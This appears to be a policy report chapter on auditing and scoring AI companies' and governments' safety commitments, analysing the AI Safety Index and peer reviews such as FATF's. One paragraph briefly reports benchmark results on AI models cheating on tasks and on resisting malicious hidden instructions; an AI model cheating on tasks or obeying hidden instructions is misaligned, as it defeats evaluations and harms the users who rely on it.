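Some evidence shouldn't be public. A full account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon, and a list of weaknesses in a company's security would help thieves. Protecting commercial secrets is a reason to keep evidence from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

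The usual solution is a confidential review with a public summary. The reviewers see everything relevant, and the public sees their conclusions and enough about their work to judge it. The Irish data protection regulator already works roughly like this, since it examines sensitive material privately and then publishes the general lessons. General lessons don't give a tracker a score for any one company, though, so a summary of an audit has to be more specific. It should state:

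- which commitments the auditors checked, over what period and against what standard
- who the auditors were, who paid them and what ties they had to the company
- what they asked to see, and what the company refused to show them
- the result for each commitment, including any breaches and what the company did about them
- what they left out of the summary, in general terms, and whether it would change a reader's view of the result

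Suppose auditors check a company's promise to limit access to its model weights. They could report that they tried 20 ways of reaching the weights from ordinary staff accounts, that two worked, that the company closed both within ten days, and that the same attempts then failed. This would show a scorer that the company had a real weakness and fixed it, and that someone outside the company confirmed the fix, without giving a thief any useful information.

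The company should be able to read the draft and point out factual errors and dangerous details within a fixed time, such as two weeks. The auditors should decide the final text, whereas OpenAI decides what its own system cards include about outside tests. A regulator should receive the full version so it can check whether the summary is fair. If a company refuses access to something important, the score should be "not verified" and the refusal should be recorded.

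Confidential review could also take some indicators off the waiting list, such as evaluation before internal use. An auditor with the access logs could publish the two counts required for that indicator, for example that seven models were in wide internal use and five of them had been tested beforehand, without naming any of the models.

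## Scoring and comparing companies and countries

After a tracker's staff gather evidence for each indicator and judge how reliable it is, they convert it into scores. They may also combine the scores into a composite index, a single figure for each company or country. The resulting rankings depend partly on the calculation method they choose.

### Yes/no, a graded scale or an expert's grade

Reviewers could score outside testing of a model in several ways. With a yes/no indicator, the company gets 1 if independent outsiders tested the model before release and 0 if they didn't. A graded scale might give 1 point for any outside test, 2 if the tester had no financial tie to the company, and 3 if the tester could also publish without the company's consent. For an expert grade, a specialist reads everything known about the testing and awards a letter grade, such as a B-.

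Scorers agree most often on yes/no indicators, but these don't show how thorough the testing was. A graded scale keeps more information, provided that each step has a written criterion. Expert graders can consider things that no rule anticipated, but outsiders can't repeat their work. For most KPIs, a yes/no test or a short graded scale is better because a company can see exactly what would change its score. Expert grades suit questions such as whether a safety framework is good.

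### Putting different units on one scale

Reporting delay comes in days and independent testing in percentages, so nobody can average them as they stand. The usual solution is the min-max formula, which converts a value x to a scale from 0 to 1:

I = (x − min) / (max − min)

The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, uses this method. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the limits for life expectancy as 20 and 85 years. Georgia's life expectancy is 74.5 years, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), so its health score is (74.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.84.

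A shorter reporting delay is better, so the numerator becomes max − x. With a minimum of 0 days and a maximum of 30, Anthropic's nine-day delay in the Philadelphia case scores 0.70 and OpenAI's 30-day delay in the Australian case scores 0.

The staff should fix the limits in advance. If they used the best and worst delays in the data instead, Anthropic would score 1 and OpenAI 0. If a third company then took 300 days to report an incident, OpenAI's score would rise to 270 / 291 = 0.93, although it had not reported anything faster. With fixed limits, however, every delay of 30 days or more scores 0, so the index can't distinguish a 30-day delay from a 300-day one.

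### Weighting the indicators

Most composite indices weight every indicator equally, which is itself a form of weighting, as the OECD handbook points out. Two of the five company KPIs chosen earlier concern incidents (reporting delay and published remedy), so equal weights give incident handling 40% of the score. Incident handling would get 50% if the staff averaged the two incident indicators, averaged the other three, and then averaged the two results.

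Another method is to have each expert divide 100 points among the indicators. The handbook considers this workable for up to about 10 or 12 indicators, which is enough for a set of eight KPIs. But it warns that international comparisons often lack an agreed policy on which to base the weights. The best safeguard is to calculate the results under several plausible sets of weights and publish them all. If the ranking barely changes, the choice of weights matters little.

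Weights in an average work as exchange rates between indicators. If external audit has twice the weight of published remedy, a company can make up for losing 0.1 on external audit by gaining 0.2 on published remedy. People who set the weights usually mean only that audits are more important, and may not intend to allow that trade.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean

The arithmetic mean of two indicators is (a + b) / 2 and the geometric mean is √(a × b). The table shows both means for three invented companies.

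| Company | Testing | Audit | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, company C's perfect testing score makes up for having no audit, whereas with the geometric mean a zero on any indicator makes the overall score zero. The geometric mean also gives companies a stronger reason to improve their weakest indicator. If company B adds 0.1 to either indicator, its arithmetic mean rises to 0.55, but its geometric mean rises to 0.42 if the improvement is in audits and only to 0.32 if it is in testing.

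UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) use the geometric mean for the Human Development Index. Zeros aren't a problem there because no country's life expectancy is near 20 years, the value that scores zero. AI companies often score zero. In spring 2026, only two of nine passed the independent testing indicator, so a geometric mean would give the other seven an overall score of zero regardless of their other results. Replacing each zero with a small number doesn't help much, because the result then depends on the number chosen. Company C would score 0.10 if the replacement were 0.01, and 0.32 if it were 0.1. For now, a tracker should use the arithmetic mean and print each company's lowest indicator beside it.

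### Missing answers

The handbook's example of the worst kind of missing data is a survey in which people with high incomes are less likely to state their income, so the gaps depend on what is being measured. An AI company's silence about its testing is probably similar. Statisticians often fill gaps with estimates, such as the average of the answers they have, but this would reward a company for not reporting.

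Suppose a company has two yeses, one no and two blanks on five indicators. It scores 40% if blanks count as no and 67% if they are left out, so leaving them out rewards companies for withholding bad news. Depending on the missing answers, its true score is between 40% and 80%. The tracker should use 40%, show the range beside it, and leave out only indicators that do not apply or are not yet due.

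### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. The latest edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered.

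The staff gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, mostly academics in machine learning and AI governance, who gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The grades are based on absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

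| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
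| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, is the weakest domain. Six of the nine companies failed it.

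The domains count equally but have different numbers of indicators. Governance has four and information sharing has ten, so an average governance indicator carries two and a half times the weight of an average information-sharing one. Two of the information-sharing indicators are weak evidence of how safely a company works. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

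The institute acknowledges several limitations of the index. Because companies control what they disclose, reviewers often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. The institute expects the current harms domain to understate real harm because that domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. The reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and their freedom to choose scoring weights makes the grades less consistent.

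Part of the difference between companies' scores in the index probably comes from whether they answered its survey, because answering gives reviewers more evidence to credit. The five companies that answered are also the top five. The same was true of the previous edition, from December 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute had answers from xAI but not from Meta. Meta then answered and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in surveys, and Meta and xAI changed in other ways too.

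Google DeepMind's result on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark made up of five tests, shows how much one missing score can matter. The evidence given to reviewers lists a score of 0.00 on the social bias test and an average of 0.87 across all five tests. By the author's calculation, that average is correct only if the zero is left out. Including it would give 0.70, below the averages for DeepSeek and Z.ai. The zero is probably a missing result, but the reviewers had to work that out. Meta's model has no results on four of the nine indicators in the domain.

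### How firm a rank is

Z.ai is fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba sixth with 0.87. Averaging their printed domain letters reverses the order. This sum is the author's own, not the institute's:

Z.ai: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.57

Alibaba: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.68

The published scores are correct. The institute averages the reviewers' grades before rounding, and the printed letters appear to be rounded down, so an F in the table can mean any average from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba has two, so rounding hides more of Z.ai's marks.

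The two could still almost as easily have ranked in the opposite order. If seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised the lower-ranked company's grade from F to D-, its overall score would rise by 0.7 / 7 / 6 = 0.017, which is probably enough to swap them. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is much firmer. To close it, every reviewer would have had to grade OpenAI about one step higher in every domain.

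Another useful test is to leave out a domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A sceptic might therefore remove existential safety, the domain that reflects those concerns most directly. The published scores and letter grades show that this would not change the companies' order, except possibly for Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers' views could still affect the other five domains.

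Removing current harms makes more difference, because xAI failed that domain while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. Without it, the author's bounds on their scores are 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai, 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba and 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, so any of the three could be fifth. Grouping them together would be more accurate than ranking them fifth, sixth and seventh.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. The objection is fair for only one of the 37 indicators, which covers protecting a model's safeguards from later modification. Mistral also has no safety framework or published whistleblower policy and did not answer the survey, none of which is related to open weights. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, came fifth.

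The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often they agreed. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without naming the reviewers, would solve most of that problem. The OECD handbook recommends publishing uncertainty bounds for scores and ranks.

Comparisons between editions are even less reliable. OpenAI's grade has dropped from C+ to C since December because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary is 2.3. The panel also shrank from eight reviewers to seven, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Some score changes are too large or too widespread for these differences to explain. xAI's score fell by 0.52, and the new indicators can't explain much of that because they belong to a domain it had already failed in December.

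### Companies under different legal systems

American companies usually publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies more often follow government rules and standards. Counting only published promises would lower Chinese companies' scores for working in a different system. The institute therefore gives reviewers notes on the Chinese rules relevant to each domain. The notes explain, for example, that a Chinese security standard for generative AI is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

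The notes make the most difference where Chinese law is strict. China requires AI companies to label AI-made content visibly and in the file's metadata, so all three Chinese companies got a yes for watermarking. The institute found no watermarking at xAI or Mistral. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers severe risks from frontier models, so the notes could not help Chinese companies much in risk assessment, where all three failed.

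How much credit a company deserves for obeying the law is debatable. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. That distinction matters when measuring a company's commitment, but not when measuring how well the public is protected, since a label required by law is as good as a voluntary one. A tracker can serve both purposes by marking each yes as "required by law" or "voluntary". Trackers will soon need these marks for American companies too, as state laws in California, New York and Illinois turn some of their promises into legal duties.

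A scorer should also judge a practice by what it achieves rather than what it is called. For example, a Chinese company's security assessment could count as independent testing if outsiders carried it out and looked for dangerous capabilities, but not if the company did the assessment itself and filed it with a regulator.

### Countries of unequal size and capacity

A ranking by level alone will put rich countries at the top every year, whatever they do. A tracker should also publish each country's progress from its own baseline, calculated in the same way as for the hospital that wanted to cut its waiting times:

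progress = (current value − baseline) / (target − baseline)

Suppose country A had 10 of its 20 commitments in use at the start and now has 12, while country B has gone from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. Both aim for 100%. Country A has more of its commitments in use, 60% against 40%, but country B has made more progress, covering 33% of the distance to its target against 20% for A. Both figures need the counts beside them, because a country with only two commitments can gain 50 percentage points by acting on one.

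A country can inflate its progress figure by choosing a low baseline or an easy target, so the tracker should set both. If a country has already met its target, the table should say "at target" instead of leaving the progress figure blank.

Another approach is to compare a country's results with its resources. UNDP subtracts each country's Human Development Index rank from its rank for income per person. Georgia gets +18 and Kuwait −29, so Georgia does much better than its income suggests and Kuwait much worse. Their index values are almost the same, although Kuwait's income per person is nearly three times Georgia's. An AI tracker could compare countries' scores on "commitments in use" with their government revenue in the same way. This method would not suit the testing body indicator, where absolute spending matters.

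### One score or a profile

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine indicators into one score or report them separately, as a profile. Those who prefer a profile object mainly that the weights in a single score are arbitrary. A single score can also hide a serious failing behind good results elsewhere.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched an AI safety tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an OpenAI model was the least likely to cheat on its tasks, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in its input, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8% of the time. Someone choosing a model to read email from strangers needs the benchmark on hidden instructions, and an average of all 17 would be of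 little use to them.

A single score also loses its qualifications when others cite it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world based on the AI Safety Index, which gave it a C+. The article covered reports linking the company's technology to a strike on a school in Iran. Military use is one of nine indicators in the index domain where Anthropic got the highest grade.

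Rankings can also attract political pressure. The World Bank used to rank 190 countries by how easy it was to do business in them. It closed the index in 2021 after an independent investigation found that officials had manipulated the rankings in favour of powerful countries, Asia Times reported. Its replacement, Business Ready, publishes separate scores by topic. A World Bank director told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the report does not use the word "rank".

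Others ranked the countries anyway. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* averaged the scores and ranked New Zealand first. In January 2026, the head of a Philippine government agency welcomed his country's rank of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

The argument for a single score is that people notice it. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies, and newspapers including The New York Times and the Financial Times covered the December edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies and that more than half of them now answer it.

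So far there is little sign that this attention has improved the companies' results. Five of eight companies answered the survey in December and five of nine in July. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta raised its score, and the group's average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Changes to the panel and the indicators may account for some of the fall, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without the index.

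The Business Ready case suggests that if a tracker publishes only a profile, someone else will make a ranking from it. It is better to lead with the profile and add one simple figure that readers can check, such as the number of KPI targets each company or country has met. "Met two of five" is crude, but it fits in a headline and shows that three targets were missed.

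## How countries review each other in other fields

Governments already review each other on money laundering, human rights and epidemics. In a peer review, a country agrees in advance to let other countries examine its record and then has to respond to their findings. This puts more pressure on the country than an index puts on a company. Mistral, for example, came last in the AI Safety Index and did not have to respond.

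| | Money laundering | Human rights | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Mutual evaluations of the Financial Action Task Force | Universal Periodic Review of the UN Human Rights Council | Joint External Evaluation of the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| What reviewers measure | 40 legal requirements and 11 results | The whole human rights record, with no fixed indicators | 56 indicators of readiness |
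| Rating scale | Four levels for laws, four for results | None | 1 to 5 |
| Reviewers | Experts from other members, then all members | Diplomats from any UN member | International experts, jointly with the country's own officials |
| Frequency | Every six years | Every four and a half to five years | Every four to five years, if the government asks |
| Published | The report, all ratings and lists of weak countries | Every document, recommendation and reply | The report and scores |
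| After a poor result | Closer monitoring, then public listing | The same recommendations next time | A national plan and offers of help |

### Whether the law exists and whether it works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It reviews its own members, and nine regional bodies use the same method to review most other countries, so the system covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

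FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) describes the two parts of every evaluation. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the laws, rules and institutions that each of FATF's 40 Recommendations requires, and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge 11 results, such as whether supervisors actually supervise banks, and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. The country has to show that its system works against the risks it faces, so it can't earn a good rating by prosecuting a lot of easy, low-risk cases.

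Countries did much better at passing laws than at making them work. FATF (2022) summarised the results for 120 countries and found that 76% had satisfactory laws and regulations overall. On preventing the use of anonymous companies to hide money, 52% had adequate laws but only 9% were substantially effective. Only 10% were effective at supervision. FATF attributes the gap to many countries taking a "tick box" approach to passing laws and not focusing on results.

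Some of the gap comes from the way FATF compiled the figures. It updated the legal ratings when countries passed better laws, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports, which go back as far as 2013. Some countries have probably improved since their assessors visited, but it would take a great deal of unrecorded improvement to close a 43-point gap.

These numbers are a reason to be cautious about the "commitments in use" indicator for governments. The Global Index on Responsible AI found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a country had an active AI framework, far above FATF's 9%. However, the index accepts any credible sign that a government has acted, whereas FATF's assessors ask whether the action achieved its purpose. AI policies would probably score far lower under FATF's test.

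### A mutual evaluation, step by step

FATF (2024) sets out the procedure in detail.

1. The members decide the order of reviews. Countries go earlier if their last report is old, their risks are high or their financial sector is large.
2. About 18 months before the final discussion, the country agrees a timetable with FATF's secretariat. At least seven months before the visit, it sends in information about its laws and risks, and FATF invites other members to say how well the country has cooperated with them.
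3. Five or six trained assessors, mostly officials from other members, visit the country. They must include a lawyer, a financial expert and someone from law enforcement.
4. Three reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own check the draft.
5. All the members discuss the report, usually for three to four hours. They can change it only by consensus.
6. FATF publishes the report after one more check for consistency.

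The working papers stay confidential and the conclusions become public, as in the confidential reviews of AI companies described earlier. A country can't use confidentiality to keep a bad report from being published, because refusing to allow timely publication makes it subject to FATF's special review for weak countries. Refusing to take part in FATF or a regional body has the same consequence. By contrast, a company loses nothing by declining to file a Hiroshima report.

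FATF also tries to secure enough reviewers by requiring every member to supply a minimum number of experts for other countries' reviews. Any member that falls short by June 2031 will have to pay a charge equal to the value of the experts it didn't provide.

The workload is manageable, but the reviews are slow. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each of its three yearly meetings, or six to nine a year. It adopted nine at the first four meetings of the current round with reports to discuss, from Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 to Mexico and the United States in October 2026. Reviewing all the members will therefore take most of the six-year cycle. Earlier cycles took ten years on average.

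### What happens to a country that does badly

The report comes with a list of priority actions. The country has three years to carry them out and automatically faces further measures if it fails (FATF 2022, summary updated June 2026).

A country's ratings determine how closely FATF monitors it in the meantime. Under the October 2024 rules, whose thresholds may have changed in the June 2026 amendment, a country with good ratings reports on itself after three years. If a country has even one non-compliant rating or one result rated low, experts from other countries check that report. FATF refers a country with much worse ratings to its International Co-operation Review Group, for example if the country fails 15 of the 40 Recommendations or scores low on six of the 11 results.

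The review group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries whose money supply exceeds $10 billion, because weaknesses there could do more damage to the international system. A country under active review normally gets a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, FATF negotiates a revised plan, asks for a political commitment to it and puts the country on a public "grey list". If the country won't commit or makes too little progress, FATF calls for banks everywhere to apply extra checks, and ultimately for countermeasures. To get off the list, a country must complete its plan and receive a visit from at least five reviewers, who confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

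FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18. The removals followed changes such as Monaco seizing more suspected criminal property and Bulgaria improving its money-laundering investigations, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

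The more serious "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and will consider them against Myanmar if it sees no further progress by February 2027.

One weakness of the system is that public statements need consensus among the members, so friendly members have some power to protect a country. Another is that the burden falls heavily on poor countries. FATF's president said in October that 84% of the results assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, and FATF now generally gives such countries two years instead of one before deciding whether to list them.

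Keeping ratings accurate between reviews is also difficult. In 2016, for example, FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners, and FATF raised the rating to largely compliant in 2024. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies, so the law no longer covered most of the companies it was written for. FATF's members can order a new rating when a country weakens its compliance with any of six core Recommendations, but company ownership isn't one of them. For other Recommendations, they can only ask the country to deal with the problem in its follow-up. FATF's next report on the United States is due in December 2026 and will show how the assessors handled the change.

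### Evidence that FATF's lists change behaviour

FATF credits its reviews for the rise in countries with satisfactory laws, from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later. That may be right, but nearly every country is reviewed, so there is no unreviewed group to compare with. Some countries would have passed these laws anyway.

In 2010, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began to list countries regularly on the basis of their evaluation results. The political scientist Julia Morse used this change to study the effect of listing in a 2019 paper in *International Organization*. She compared when listed and unlisted countries made the financing of terrorism a crime to the standard that FATF required. Listed countries did so faster, and the effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets. Morse explains this by arguing that banks and investors treat the list as information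 about risk. FATF cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks may charge a listed country's banks more or stop dealing with them.

Morse's study is strong evidence that listing leads countries to pass laws, but weak evidence about whether those laws work, which FATF also measures. A parliament can pass a law in a few months to get off a list, and FATF's own data show that such laws often achieve little.

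Studies of money flows broadly support the market explanation but disagree about the size of the effect:

- Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
- Collin, Cook and Soramäki, writing for the Center for Global Development in 2016, used records of international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.
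- Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro looked at cross-border bank flows in 2017 and found no robust effect of listing.

The 7.6% figure is very large, and I would not build a policy on it. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving those countries for other reasons. A modest loss of business is easier to believe, and for a country that depends on foreign banks, even the threat of losing business may be enough to make it act.

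### Reviews without ratings

The Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights records of all 193 members of the United Nations. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, began the fourth round in November 2022 and is due to finish it in 2027. Reviewers judge each country against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties it has ratified and its own voluntary pledges. Because it includes voluntary pledges, this is the closest of the three systems to a review of AI promises.

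The reviewers receive the government's own report, a compilation of what UN bodies have said about the country, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. The government then appears before other states in Geneva for three and a half hours. Any UN member may speak and make recommendations, and a country often receives 200 or more. Three states drawn by lot help write up the result.

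The government either "supports" or merely "notes" each recommendation, and it can't have any deleted. The Council adopts the final report a few months later, and the next review is supposed to start from what the government did about the recommendations it supported.

The country under review receives no score and faces no penalty for a bad record. The Council can take up cases of persistent non-cooperation, but some countries have still missed their reviews. Israel missed its review in January 2013, though it took part later that year, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

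The best-known estimate of the results of the UN's Universal Periodic Review comes from UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the process. In 2014 it reported that 48% of recommendations had led to at least partial action by about halfway to the next review. The figure is based on responses from governments, UN agencies and campaign groups, so it depends on who replied and how generously they judged progress. It also doesn't show that the review caused the action, since a government can easily support a recommendation to do something it already plans to do.

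Edward McMahon, a political scientist, sorted the recommendations by how much they demanded and found that states were less likely to accept the more specific ones. The New Delhi declaration shows the same pattern. If an AI review lets governments choose which recommendations to support, they will pick the easy ones, and the share they carry out will overstate their progress. The review should publish the share of all recommendations carried out next to the share of supported ones.

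### Readiness scores and COVID-19

WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Until then, countries had mostly scored their own readiness for epidemics. The evaluation is voluntary, and more than 100 countries have had one.

The current version, from 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency management. The country scores itself first. A team of international experts then visits for about a week, questions officials and agrees on final scores with them, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The results feed into a national plan for health security, which donors can use to decide what to fund. A low score brings advice and sometimes money, so a government has less reason to hide its weaknesses than under FATF.

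Four years after the first evaluations, COVID-19 tested whether the scores predicted how well countries would handle a pandemic. The United States had received high marks in its 2016 evaluation and ranked first of 195 countries in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by research organisations, but it had recorded more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. In an early analysis in 2020, Haider and colleagues reported that neither the evaluation scores nor the index was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died.

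A much larger study in The Lancet in 2022 covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as the age of the population. It also found that the readiness measures did not explain infection or death rates. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in the government and in each other. If this association was causal, raising every country's trust in government to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising people's trust in each other to that level about 40%.

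There is a reasonable defence of the scores. Rich countries generally score higher, but they also have older populations and count their deaths more completely, and both make these countries look worse. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues compared countries on excess deaths, which include those that nobody recorded as COVID-19, and adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index then did better. This result partly supports the index, but the study did not test WHO's evaluation.

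Together, the studies suggest that readiness scores measure real capacity but not whether leaders will use it or whether the public will cooperate. The "testing body" indicator has the same weakness, because a government can ignore even a well-staffed institute.

### The end of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, though not a peer review, shows the pressure any scorer can come under. Governments cared a great deal about it. India, for example, made its rank a political goal and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

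In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data through internal channels, and the Bank suspended the report that August. Its own checks found problems in the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose findings came out in September 2021, and ended the series the same month.

China had ranked 78th and was on course to fall to 85th in the 2018 edition. According to WilmerHale, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to find a way to improve the ranking. Staff changed some of the inputs, and China stayed at 78th. The Bank's managers were seeking a capital increase at the time and needed China's support. In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the kingdom replaced Jordan as the most improved country.

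Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed them and kept her in the job, judging that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The Bank never disputed that staff had changed the data.

Doing Business was vulnerable to pressure over its scores because its scorers reported to managers who were negotiating with the countries being scored, and because the Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their results. An AI tracker that takes money from a developer, or whose director also negotiates access to that developer's models, would have the same problem. The tracker can protect itself by keeping a public log of every change to a score after the first draft, with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it, so that any pressure from managers is at least on record.

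A ranking also magnifies small changes. A few altered answers were worth seven places to China, which gave people a reason to alter them.

### Which of these conditions AI has

Of the three systems, the evidence of changing what governments do is strongest for FATF. It differs from the other two in having precise standards, deadlines, ratings, and penalties that come from markets. The research can't fully separate the effects of these features, though Morse's finding about market ties suggests that the penalties matter a lot. Proposals to copy such systems for AI, including FATF's, have been around for years, and Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) is an early collection of them.

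Market consequences are the hardest part to copy. Grey-listing hurts because the listed country needs foreign banks more than they need it. In AI, most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and customers elsewhere depend on their models, so a warning about either country would probably do it little harm. Companies are easier to pressure. If insurers, large customers and government purchasers trusted a review, they could refuse to deal with a developer that failed it, as banks do with risky clients.

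AI also lacks agreed standards. FATF's assessors assess countries against 40 Recommendations that more than 200 jurisdictions have accepted. In autumn 2026, the leaders of the UN dialogue's safety strand were still asking for a common baseline for AI. The EU's code of practice is precise enough to assess against, but it is a European code and covers companies rather than countries.

Few governments have staff who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, but lawyers and officials from a country with no AI industry can still review another government. Their job is mostly to find out whether its regulator has opened cases, hired people and used its powers. Governments' willingness to take part is a bigger problem, since the United States has stayed away from a human rights review and is not among the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. Divisions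 between governments have affected even FATF, whose suspension of Russia still stood in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

A six-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than three years after making it, and several companies rewrote their frameworks within a year. An AI review would need something like FATF's power to reopen a rating when a country weakens its rules. That power would have to cover every commitment, so that reviewers would not leave a change like the American one on company ownership until the next report.

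## Running a review of AI commitments and finding the gaps

A review of AI commitments can follow the same steps as FATF, in the same order, but FATF spends about 18 months on each country, and AI policy changes faster than that. The timetable below fits a review of about 20 countries into one year. The reports come out each May because the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and campaign groups, will next be held in New York in May 2027.

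| Step | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and indicators | June and July | A list of what reviewers will check |
| Self-assessment | August and September | A completed form from each government, with documents |
| Desk check | October and November | First scores from written evidence |
| Interviews or visit | December and January | Answers to questions the documents left open |
| Draft | February | A report on each country |
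| Reply | March | Corrections and a written response |
| Publication | May | All the reports on one day |
| Plan of remedies | By the end of July | Steps, dates and responsible offices |
| Follow-up | The next January | Progress on every step then due |

### The choices at each step

The best scope for a review is the same eight KPIs for every country, with an annex on anything else a country has signed. A common set of indicators makes results comparable and shows which commitments a country has not made. Reviewers could instead judge each country only on what it has signed, as in the UN's human rights review. Few governments could call that unfair, but a country that has signed little would pass easily. Countries should approve the common set together, with no right to opt out of single indicators.

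In the self-assessment, a government can supply documents only or score itself as well. Governments may be tempted to score themselves generously, but if one gives its testing body full marks and the reviewers don't, both sides know what to discuss before anyone travels. The secretariat (the review's permanent staff) should keep the self-scores from the reviewers until the desk check is over, so that the scores don't influence it.

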